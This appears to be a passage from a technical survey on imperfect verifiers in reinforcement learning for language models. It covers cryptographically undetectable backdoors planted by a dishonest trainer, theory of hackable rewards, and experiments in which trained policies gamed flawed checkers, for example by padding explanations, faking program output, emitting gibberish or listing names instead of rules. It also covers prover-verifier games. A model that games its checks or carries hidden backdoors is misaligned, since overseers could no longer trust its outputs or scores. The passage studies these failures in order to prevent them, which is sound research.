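A worst-case bound requires knowing how far any possible attack can be from one that the developer has checked. Let $d$ measure the distance between attacks, and let $B$ be the finite set of checked attacks, each with a gain of at most $\varepsilon$. The covering radius $r$ is the largest distance from any possible attack to the nearest member of $B$. Suppose also that the gain is Lipschitz with constant $L$, meaning that it differs by at most $L\,d(z,b)$ between any two attacks $z$ and $b$. For any attack $z$, let $b$ be the nearest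 checked attack. Then

$$\text{gain}(z)\;\le\;\text{gain}(b)+L\,d(z,b)\;\le\;\varepsilon+L\,r .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.02$, $L=2$ and $r=0.05$, for example, no attack can gain more than 0.12.

Both $L$ and $r$ are hard to obtain for text. Testing pairs of attacks gives only a lower bound on $L$, because an untested pair may require a larger $L$. A single word or punctuation mark can change a judge's verdict, so $L$ may be very large if $d$ counts changed words. A small $r$ requires a checked attack near every possible text on every problem, and there are far too many texts to do this. Using a cruder distance, with every two different texts at distance 1, doesn't help. $L$ is then at most 1, but $r$ is also 1 until the developer has checked every text, so the bound is useless.

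Shihab and Afrin put estimates from the real Qwen model into the formula, using distances between cells instead of between texts. The result was 0.48 when they counted the 5 to 20 most vulnerable cells as checked, and 0.02 when they counted all 25. They don't present the 0.02 as a certificate, because two attacks in the same cell can be very different, and the estimate of $L$ (0.46) was only the largest ratio they observed.

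They also repaired the model by training it on the attacks they had found. On 54 new problems, the number with a successful attack fell from eight to between two and four, depending on the training run. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so the worst attack was still more than half as strong as before. Training on randomly chosen attacks worked just as well as using the strongest attack from each cell. Other researchers train the process reward model and an attacking generator together, so the attacks keep changing.

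### Errors planted by a dishonest trainer

Besides the errors that arise by accident in training, a dishonest trainer can deliberately plant errors in a verifier and hide them so well that no efficient test will find them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this for classifiers under standard cryptographic assumptions. The trainer keeps a secret key and delivers a model that appears normal. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input so that the model gives whatever output they want. If the model is a verifier, they can use this to get any wrong answer accepted.

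One backdoor construction works for any model and relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks small details of the input for a valid signature and changes its output if it finds one. If signatures are infeasible to forge, a tester who can only query the model cannot feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. This makes the backdoor harder to test for than the earlier verifier that accepts any answer followed by a fixed string, where one leaked output reveals the string. However, a prover without the key can't use the backdoor either.

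The other constructions hide the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data, but they only work for simpler models. In these constructions, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

| Model | What the tester can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Outputs only | Digital signatures are infeasible to forge |
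| Random Fourier features (a simple classifier on top of randomly chosen wave functions) | Weights and training data | Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which follows from the worst-case hardness of certain lattice problems |
| Network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Weights and training data | Sparse principal component analysis is hard, based on the difficulty of finding a fully connected group hidden in a random graph |

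Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove the stronger result for large language models, so the result doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor in a modern judge from an expert who has its weights. But it does rule out a general method of certifying that a classifier is robust. Suppose some training algorithm always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and a trainer could plant undetectable backdoors in them. The altered classifiers would be vulnerable on every input, but any efficient test that passed the robust classifiers would also pass the altered ones. To rule out a backdoor, the user would need to know how the trainer produced the model.

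An attacker who controls only some of the training labels has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) observes that a training procedure that installs a hidden trigger rule from labelled examples has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot install it that way. The defender still needs examples of triggered inputs, which may be difficult to get. The result concerns recovering the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor, and it does not cover backdoors planted through the random numbers or directly in the weights.

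Goldwasser and colleagues consider several defences that don't require detecting the backdoor. The user can supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the trainer ran the algorithm correctly, but such proofs take a lot of computation and don't help if the user relies on the trainer to choose the algorithm. Further training by the user may not remove the backdoor, since the signature-based kind can survive gradient descent. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the trigger, but only if the user knows roughly how much the attacker will change the input.

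*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) returns to the problem of removing backdoors without detecting them. As a simple example of how this can be possible, suppose the true function $f$ is linear over the integers modulo a prime, and a model computes it correctly on 99% of random inputs but has a hidden trigger. To evaluate $f$ at a suspicious input $x$, the user draws a random $s$, queries the model at $x+s$ and at $s$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query by itself is uniformly random, whatever the attacker put in $x$, so both answers are right with probability at least 98%. When both are right, their difference is $f(x+s)-f(s)=f(x)$. Repeating this with new values of $s$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The method depends on an identity that links the answer at $x$ to answers at random points,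 and the validity of a written argument has no obvious identity of this kind.

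## Reinforcement learning against a fixed verifier

In reinforcement learning, the prover is a policy, a model that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a problem. At each training step, the policy answers some problems several times, the verifier scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This makes the policy an adaptive prover, even though it has no intent to deceive and may start with no information about the verifier. If it happens to write a wrong answer that passes, the algorithm makes similar answers more likely. The next version of the policy then earns more reward for such answers, which makes them more likely still.

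Best-of-N selection does not change the policy, so an error that fools the verifier in one answer out of 10,000 stays that rare however many answers the user draws, whereas training can make it the policy's usual answer. Training also favours errors that fool the verifier on every problem, because they earn reward each time, while a correct solution to one problem may be of little use on the next. The policies that learned to write empty answers or a single introductory sentence had found errors of this kind.

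Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem. If answer $i$ gets reward $r_i$, and the group has mean reward $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the answer's advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If all answers in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

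### Rewards that cannot be hacked

A proxy reward is a score that stands in for what the designer cares about. Let $U_c(\pi)$ be the average ground truth of policy $\pi$'s answers and $U_v(\pi)$ their average verifier score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the pair of rewards hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

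$$U_v(\pi)>U_v(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad U_c(\pi)<U_c(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form an unhackable pair if switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. Such a pair is uninteresting when one reward is the same for all policies or when both rank all policies identically.

Their main theorem says that nothing else is possible on a set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its probabilities. The proof is short when the policy gives one answer to one problem with finitely many possible answers. Write the ground truth and the scores as vectors with one entry per answer, and subtract each vector's mean to get $\tilde c$ and $\tilde v$. Suppose neither is zero and the angle between them is $\theta$. Now shift the policy's probabilities slightly in the direction

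$$\delta=\frac{\tilde c}{|\tilde c|}-\frac{\tilde v}{|\tilde v|}.$$

The entries of $\delta$ sum to zero, so the probabilities still sum to one. The true reward changes in proportion to $\tilde c\cdot\delta=|\tilde c|(1-\cos\theta)$, and the proxy changes in proportion to $\tilde v\cdot\delta=-|\tilde v|(1-\cos\theta)$. One rises while the other falls unless $\theta=0$. An unhackable proxy must therefore have the form $v=a\,c+b$ with $a>0$.

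A verifier that only accepts or rejects is unhackable only if it accepts every right answer (perfect completeness) and rejects every wrong one (perfect soundness). Considering only policies that already score well, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't remove this requirement, because these sets also contain open sets, as Skalse and colleagues show.

A finite set of policies allows more unhackable proxies. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if, for each room, the robot either always cleans it or never does. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more to the owner. They prove that interesting unhackable proxies always exist for finite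 sets. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof needs, which excludes sets where the policies' behaviour varies along a single line.

This helps little with language models, which sample their outputs at random. If the robot can also clean a room with some probability, the first proxy becomes hackable too. That proxy gives a higher score to a robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, than to a robot that cleans the kitchen every day.

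The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts policies with a low score and high true reward, which training is unlikely to find, and it applies regardless of the size of the disagreement. So a hackable proxy may do no harm in a given training run. But the theorem shows that any guarantee for an imperfect verifier has to come from limits on the policies training can reach.

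### Low average error does not prevent large losses

A developer might hope that a verifier with a very low error rate on the initial policy's answers is safe to optimise. But the error rate limits the damage only while the policy stays close to where it started. Let $\pi_0$ be the initial policy and let $M$ be the largest factor by which training has raised the probability of any answer. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|v-c|\;\le\;M\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}|v-c| .$$

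Suppose the verifier scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, except for one wrong string on each problem, which it scores 1.1. The initial policy is right 40% of the time and writes that string once in a million answers. The verifier's average error on the initial policy's answers is then about one in a million, but the policy with the highest possible score always writes the string and is never right. For that policy $M$ is a million, and the bound only limits the average error to at most 1.1.

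Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for the policy's KL divergence from $\pi_0$. In this example, always writing the string gives a divergence of $\ln 10^6\approx13.8$, while always answering correctly gives only $\ln(1/0.4)\approx0.9$. Answering correctly gives the higher total if the penalty is more than about 0.008 per unit of divergence. But on a problem that the initial policy solves only once in a million attempts, both options have the same divergence, so writing the string gives the higher total whatever the penalty.

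The definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) fits this case better. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward on the outputs of a reference policy. Under the definition as stated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. With $\pi_0$ as the reference, the verifier in the example has a correlation of almost 1 and is still hackable.

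### Random errors scale the learning signal

An error is random if it depends only on whether the answer is right. The average reward is then the verifier's acceptance rate, $T$ for right answers and $F$ for wrong ones. If the policy is right with probability $p$, the average over all its answers is

$$\bar r=pT+(1-p)F=F+Jp,\qquad J=T-F.$$

Subtracting this average gives the expected advantages before division by the standard deviation:

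$$\text{right: } T-\bar r=J(1-p),\qquad \text{wrong: } F-\bar r=-Jp .$$

With a perfect verifier, these would be $1-p$ and $-p$. Random errors therefore multiply the expected learning signal by $J$, also known as Youden's index.

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, so $T=0.7$, $F=0.2$ and $J=T-F=0.5$. If the policy is right 40% of the time, the average reward is 0.4. Right answers then have an expected advantage of 0.3 and wrong ones −0.2, half of the 0.6 and −0.4 that a perfect verifier would give.

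Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse how training develops under GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma^2=\bar r(1-\bar r)$. In a simplified model with one problem and very many small updates, the share of wrong answers $w=1-p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

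where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This gives three regimes:

- If $J>0$, wrong answers die out and accuracy approaches 100%.
- If $J=0$, the verdicts carry no information and accuracy has no tendency to rise or fall.
- If $J<0$, wrong answers take over and accuracy approaches zero.

In the first regime, noise changes how fast the model learns but not what it eventually learns. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial noise and confirmed that learning changes direction at $J=0$.

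The delay can still be large. With false rejections, the share of wrong answers in the model eventually shrinks like $1/t$, compared with $1/t^2$ for a perfect verifier. In the example with $J=0.5$, a policy that starts at 40% accuracy takes about five times as long to reach 1% wrong answers as it would with a perfect verifier, and about fifteen times as long to reach 0.1%. A developer with a fixed budget may not be able to distinguish this delay from a lower final accuracy. The model also applies only if the initial policy sometimes gets the problem right, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

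Experiments with random noise only partly agree with the theory. Gupta and Joshi summarise one by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), who reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions reversed, although the average $J$ was 0.4. In experiments by Rad and colleagues, false acceptances also did more harm than false rejections at the same $J$. With $J=0.3$, policies ended at 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% for a clean verifier. With a KL penalty, noise can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning, because the policy settles where the weakened signal balances the penalty.

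Accuracy can also rise when $J=0$. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gains were small or absent for other model families, and researchers disagree about the cause. The training algorithm may amplify habits the model already has, or the model may have seen the test questions before. Either way, a rising benchmark score does not by itself show that a verifier supplied useful information.

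### Systematic errors and learnable triggers

A systematic error depends on some property of the answer, so the policy can learn to produce or avoid answers with that property. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly. They altered the exact verifier in various ways and trained a separate policy against each version for 500 steps. The table shows each policy's accuracy on new problems after training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B was right 20.6% of the time and OLMo3-7B 16.2%.

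| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
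| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false rejections did little harm because the policies learned to avoid them. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

Systematic false acceptances were much worse, but their effect depended on the trigger. "Certainly" is a harmless opening that the policy could write before a normal calculation. Rewarding "python" led the policy to write what looked like a computer program, followed by a made-up output. Once nearly every answer contains the trigger, all answers get the same reward and learning stops. Accuracy then stays low if the new way of answering is bad.

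Neither the initial error rate nor the initial $J$ predicts this outcome. Suppose that 5% of the initial policy's wrong answers contain the trigger and the verifier makes no other errors. Then $F=0.05$, $T=1$ and $J=0.95$, which is far better than the $J=0.5$ of the verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers at random. But $F$ is an average over wrong answers with the trigger, which earn full reward, and wrong answers without it, which earn nothing. Training shifts the policy towards wrong answers with the trigger, so $F$ rises towards 1 and $J$ falls towards 0, although the formula still describes the verifier at each moment.

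In another test, Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses only on one side of the true value. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted near misses on both sides, but the policy trained on it did worse. One-sided errors probably push the policy towards consistently over- or underestimating.

They found a better predictor, which they call the conditional advantage of a trigger. To compute it, they sample answers from the initial policy, calculate advantages using the exact verifier and average them over the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means these answers are right more often than other answers to the same problems. They then trained 51 policies, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. The table gives four examples.

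| Trigger | Share of initial answers | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually led to collapse. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" repeated the instructions and never gave an answer. Rare triggers with a negative advantage tended to disappear before the policy could learn to use them. Triggers with a positive advantage spread along with good answers, and accuracy then stopped rising too early. These results suggest a trend but don't establish a general rule, because each phrase was tested in one run on one kind of arithmetic. Computing the conditional advantage also requires true labels and a guess at the trigger.

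Whether the flaw does harm also depends on the initial policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw did not harm it. Egashira and colleagues also tried using the exact verifier on some training steps. Using it every ten steps was enough to bring most of the plateauing runs close to normal accuracy, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. The policies usually kept writing the trigger, which made every answer pass the flawed verifier, so they could then learn only from the steps with the exact verifier.

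### Measuring a verifier's errors before training

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found that the kind of failure can be predicted in a setting where the true reward can be computed exactly. The task is to explain the decisions of a program that allows or blocks an action by applying a list of rules to ten features of the situation, such as the tool in use and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a computer can find every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and from which no feature can be dropped.

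The true score of an explanation is the F1 score of the features it cites, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the share of the best-matching minimal reason that the explanation covers. Suppose three features form the only minimal reason. An explanation that cites only those features scores 1. An explanation that also cites five irrelevant features has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so it scores 0.55.

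The researchers built seven degraded verifiers, each with a different fault. They measured each one's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Fault | Selection error | Final true score |
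|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noisy, 5% per feature | Randomly misreads which features the explanation cites | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% per feature | Same | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
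| Noisy, 30% per feature | Same | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | Lacks one of the rules | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a model to read which features the explanation cites | 0.090 | 0.865 |

In the first run with the sufficiency verifier, the proxy score ended at 0.940 while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, which this verifier does not penalise. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when three were enough.

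The outcome-only verifier failed differently, because all the explanations soon stated the right decision and got full reward, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Noise weakened the signal, and since each explanation involves ten features, misreading 15% of features affects about 80% of explanations. The coarse and stale verifiers often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and they did little or no harm.

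Selection error is closely related to $J$. If a verifier only accepts or rejects, its errors are random and each pair contains one right and one wrong answer, then

$$\text{selection error}=F(1-T)+\tfrac12\big[TF+(1-T)(1-F)\big]=\frac{1-J}{2}.$$

A selection error of one half corresponds to $J=0$. This test's advantage came largely from the explanations it used. Arunkumar and colleagues constructed accurate, incomplete and padded ones, so the sample included padding, the fault that the policy later learned. With a sample of ordinary explanations that had little padding, the test might have missed this fault.

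In the first set of runs, the harm was roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of steps that taught the policy anything. The constant of proportionality was 2.3 times as large for verifiers that scored explanations too high on average as for those that scored them too low. An overgenerous verifier can reward the policy for wrong answers, whereas an overly strict one mostly fails to reward good ones.

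The size of the harm did not replicate. The researchers rewrote the training program in another software framework and varied the model, the numerical precision and the initial training. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true score relative to exact training in all ten new runs, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. In three runs, the effect was within two standard errors of zero. None of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the smaller effect. The four kinds of outcome and the greater harm from overgenerous verifiers did recur, so the audit can be used to anticipate a kind of failure but not its severity.

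### Three kinds of real checker

The faults in these two studies were artificial. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared verifiers that developers use to match mathematical answers against a reference. Rule-based programs were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. A generative verifier, which writes out its reasoning before its verdict, can recognise many of these correct answers, so the researchers used one to recheck whatever the rules had rejected.

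With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter generative verifier, this raised the policy's best average accuracy on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. Fine-tuning the verifier raised its recall on a fixed test from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%, but the policy trained against it reached only 55.6%. After about 450 training iterations, the verifier's reward rose sharply, while the reward according to GPT-4o, which served as the ground truth, later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish.

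A discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, was not hacked in the same setting. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. It had also resisted nearly all of the fixed attacks that Huang and colleagues tried, perhaps because it writes no reasoning for an answer to mislead. However, this is only one training run, and the off-the-shelf generative verifier wasn't hacked during training either, even though one type of attack fooled it 22% of the time. The researchers suggest that their policy was too weak to find the generative verifier's flaws, which could also explain the discriminative verifier's result.

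A checker can also fail while carrying out its specification exactly. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked models for a logical rule that explains which trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tests only whether the output gives each listed train the right direction. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of stating a rule. To detect this, the researchers rename the trains and check the same output again, because only a real rule would still pass.

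Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the renaming checker. With the original checker, the two rewards diverged from about step 250, and the gap reached 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. Some released models took the same shortcut. GPT-5 nano gave lists that passed only the original checker on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks, while GPT-5 did so on one. The researchers found no such outputs from models that, as far as they know, had no training with verifiable rewards. Two of the three Olmo models with such training didn't produce any either, so this training doesn't always lead to the shortcut.

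In the third study, flawed tests did no measurable harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred additional ones. The original tests accept some wrong programs. Policies trained on them received 8.37 points more reward, but their pass rate on new tasks was only 0.20 points lower, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. Both versions improved by less than three points on new tasks, so a 0.75-point loss would still be a sizeable part of the gain from training.

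The policies had little to learn from these errors. Wrong programs that pass the tests for different tasks usually have nothing in common. When a right program and a wrong one both pass, they get the same reward, so training does not favour the wrong one. The whole learning signal favours errors only when every passing program in a group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of groups with any passing program. Zhang found that the share of false acceptances did not grow during training, and that the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Two other small models gave similar results. Larger models, or models trained for much longer, might still learn to exploit weak tests.

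### Whether an imperfect verifier is good enough

Gupta and Joshi report that when Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye reversed every verdict in up to 15% of the groups of answers in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), the best validation reward stayed within two points of the run with no reversals. The paper's other results are less reassuring. Reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered the reward by 3.0 to 4.7 points, and the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model as the verifier, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

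Zhu and Kang (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two claims by pointing out that they concern different kinds of error. Random reversals do not favour any particular mistake, so their effects partly cancel out over many problems. If a problem's reference answer is taken from the model's own mistakes, the checker rejects right answers to that problem and accepts a wrong answer that the policy already tends to give. $J$ is negative on that problem, although the average over all problems may still be high. The measured losses also differ less than the titles suggest.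 Lv and colleagues' random reversals on 40% of questions cut the MATH-500 score by 3.8 points, which is within the range Zhu and Kang found for wrong references, although the training conditions were different.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies in their survey that the structure of the errors determines how they affect training, while the error rate determines how severely. Random errors mostly slow learning, errors that the policy cannot trigger lower accuracy gradually or have a limited effect, and false acceptances that it can trigger can cause plateaus or collapse. The result also depends on whether the policy can produce the trigger, how long it trains and how often it earns reward by solving the task correctly. This explains why similar error rates led to different results for Zhang's programming tests and for the artificial triggers. But the evidence comes from a narrow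 range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

### What gradient correction can and cannot fix

If a developer knows the verifier's error rates, they can adjust the rewards to compensate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) study two such methods in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The first, called backward correction, replaces the reward $r$ with

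$$\hat r=\frac{r-F}{T-F}.$$

With $T=0.7$ and $F=0.2$, an accepted answer gets 1.6 and a rejected one gets −0.4. On average, a right answer then gets $0.7\times1.6-0.3\times0.4=1$ and a wrong one gets $0.2\times1.6-0.8\times0.4=0$, as with a perfect verifier. But dividing by $J$ magnifies random variation, so the method becomes unstable as $J$ approaches zero. Once the group's mean is subtracted, the correction amounts to dividing every advantage by $J$, which Egashira and colleagues describe as effectively a change in the learning rate. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel the correction, so the correction has to be applied after that step.

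The second method, forward correction, needs only the false rejection rate. The developer can estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the artificial false rejections depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

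Both methods assume that the error rates depend only on whether the answer is right. Forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers, even when it was given the true error rates, because those errors depend on the question and on which wrong answer the policy gives. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger. Backward correction could not remove such an error because it gives every accepted answer the same reward. A wrong answer with the trigger still gets the same reward as a right answer, and a higher reward than a wrong answer the verifier rejects. To prevent this, the developer has to change which answers the verifier accepts.

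## Training the verifier and the prover against each other

A developer can train a verifier on outputs that have fooled it, but doing this once with a fixed set of attacks leaves errors that a new search can find. Adversarial training therefore repeats a cycle in which a prover learns to fool the current verifier and the verifier learns from the prover's successes. The verifier is sound if no prover can fool it. In some idealised games, the verifier is provably sound at the end point of this process, but it is much less certain that real training gets close to such an end point.

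### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, define the game for yes-or-no questions. The prover sees a question $x$ and sends a message $z$. The verifier sees both and gives a probability $v(x,z)$ that the answer is yes. The losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_V=-\log\big(\text{probability given to the true answer}\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_P=-\log v(x,z).$$

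The verifier does best when it answers correctly, while the prover does best when the verifier says yes, whether or not yes is correct. If the correct answer is yes, both gain when the prover sends a proof that the verifier can follow. If it is no, the prover gains by deceiving the verifier.

A move in this game is the choice of a whole strategy, which in practice means a set of network weights. If one player moves first, it chooses knowing that the other will respond as well as possible, and the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium. If both move at once, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. The players may also learn the question before, between or after their moves. This gives eight orders, and Anil and colleagues worked out which of these have equilibria that match complete and sound protocols.

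| Order | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once, then question | Yes | No | The players ignore each other |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | The prover's messages carry no information |
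| Question before the verifier's move (four orders) | No | No | The verifier memorises one answer |

The two verifier-first orders work because the verifier gets zero loss only by committing to a complete and sound strategy. If it does, the prover's best response is to send a valid proof whenever one exists, and the verifier's loss is zero. Under any other strategy, the verifier either misses some true claims or can be persuaded to accept some false ones. The prover will exploit any such flaw, so the verifier's loss is positive and it would do better to switch. The argument assumes that such a strategy is available to the verifier, much like the assumption in learning theory that the target is in the hypothesis class $H$.

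If the prover moves first, it has an incentive to send uninformative messages. Suppose that half of the answers are yes. The prover's loss is 0.69 if its messages carry no information, because the verifier can then only answer 0.5 every time. If the messages distinguish true claims from false ones, the verifier will give the false ones a probability near zero, which makes the prover's loss very large.

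The verifier also moves first in use, since a developer fixes its weights and provers can then adapt to them. But Stackelberg equilibria take a lot of computation to find, so Anil and colleagues alternated between training the two networks to look for a Nash equilibrium, then checked whether the verifier could withstand a prover that moved after it.

In one of their two tasks, each image contained a small plus sign and the verifier had to determine its colour. The verifier could inspect only part of the image, so the prover told it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier, then trained the prover further and also optimised individual messages directly. The verifier still rejected all or nearly all false claims. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim, because the pair had settled on a private code that a dishonest prover could also use.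 Accuracy during training would not have revealed this difference.

### Merlin–Arthur classifiers

Private codes are also a problem for systems that explain their decisions. Suppose one network shows part of a photograph to a second network, which must decide whether the photograph is of a boat or an island. Every photograph contains both sea and sky, so neither feature indicates the class. But the first network could show the sea for boats and the sky for islands, and the second would always be right.

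*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adds an adversary to prevent this. Merlin picks a feature meant to lead the verifier, Arthur, to the right class, while the adversary, Morgana, picks one meant to lead him to the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know who sent the feature and may answer "don't know". If Arthur accepts the sky as evidence of an island, Morgana can fool him by showing him the sky from a photograph of a boat.

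The completeness error $\epsilon_c$ is the rate at which Merlin fails to convince Arthur, and the soundness error $\epsilon_s$ is the rate at which Morgana succeeds, each taken for the worse of the two classes. Both can be estimated from test data. They give a lower bound on the average precision of Merlin's features, which is the chance that another random input containing the same feature belongs to the same class. When the classes are equally common,

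$$\text{precision}\;\ge\;1-\epsilon_c-\frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}.$$

The number $\alpha$ measures Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's by comparing how often each convinces Arthur of a class, on inputs that contain a feature Merlin successfully uses for that class. Morgana only has to be about as good as Merlin at finding the features he uses, and doesn't have to find every possible deception.

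In some datasets, Merlin can indicate the class of most images using features that are individually uninformative, and the number $\kappa$ describes this property. In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues with $\kappa=6$, one class has six images with a single fish each and one image with six pieces of fruit. The other class has six images with a single piece of fruit each and one image with six fish. Each individual fish or piece of fruit appears once in each class, so its precision is only 50%. But if Merlin uses fish for the first class and fruit for the second, the strategy fails on only two of the 14 images.

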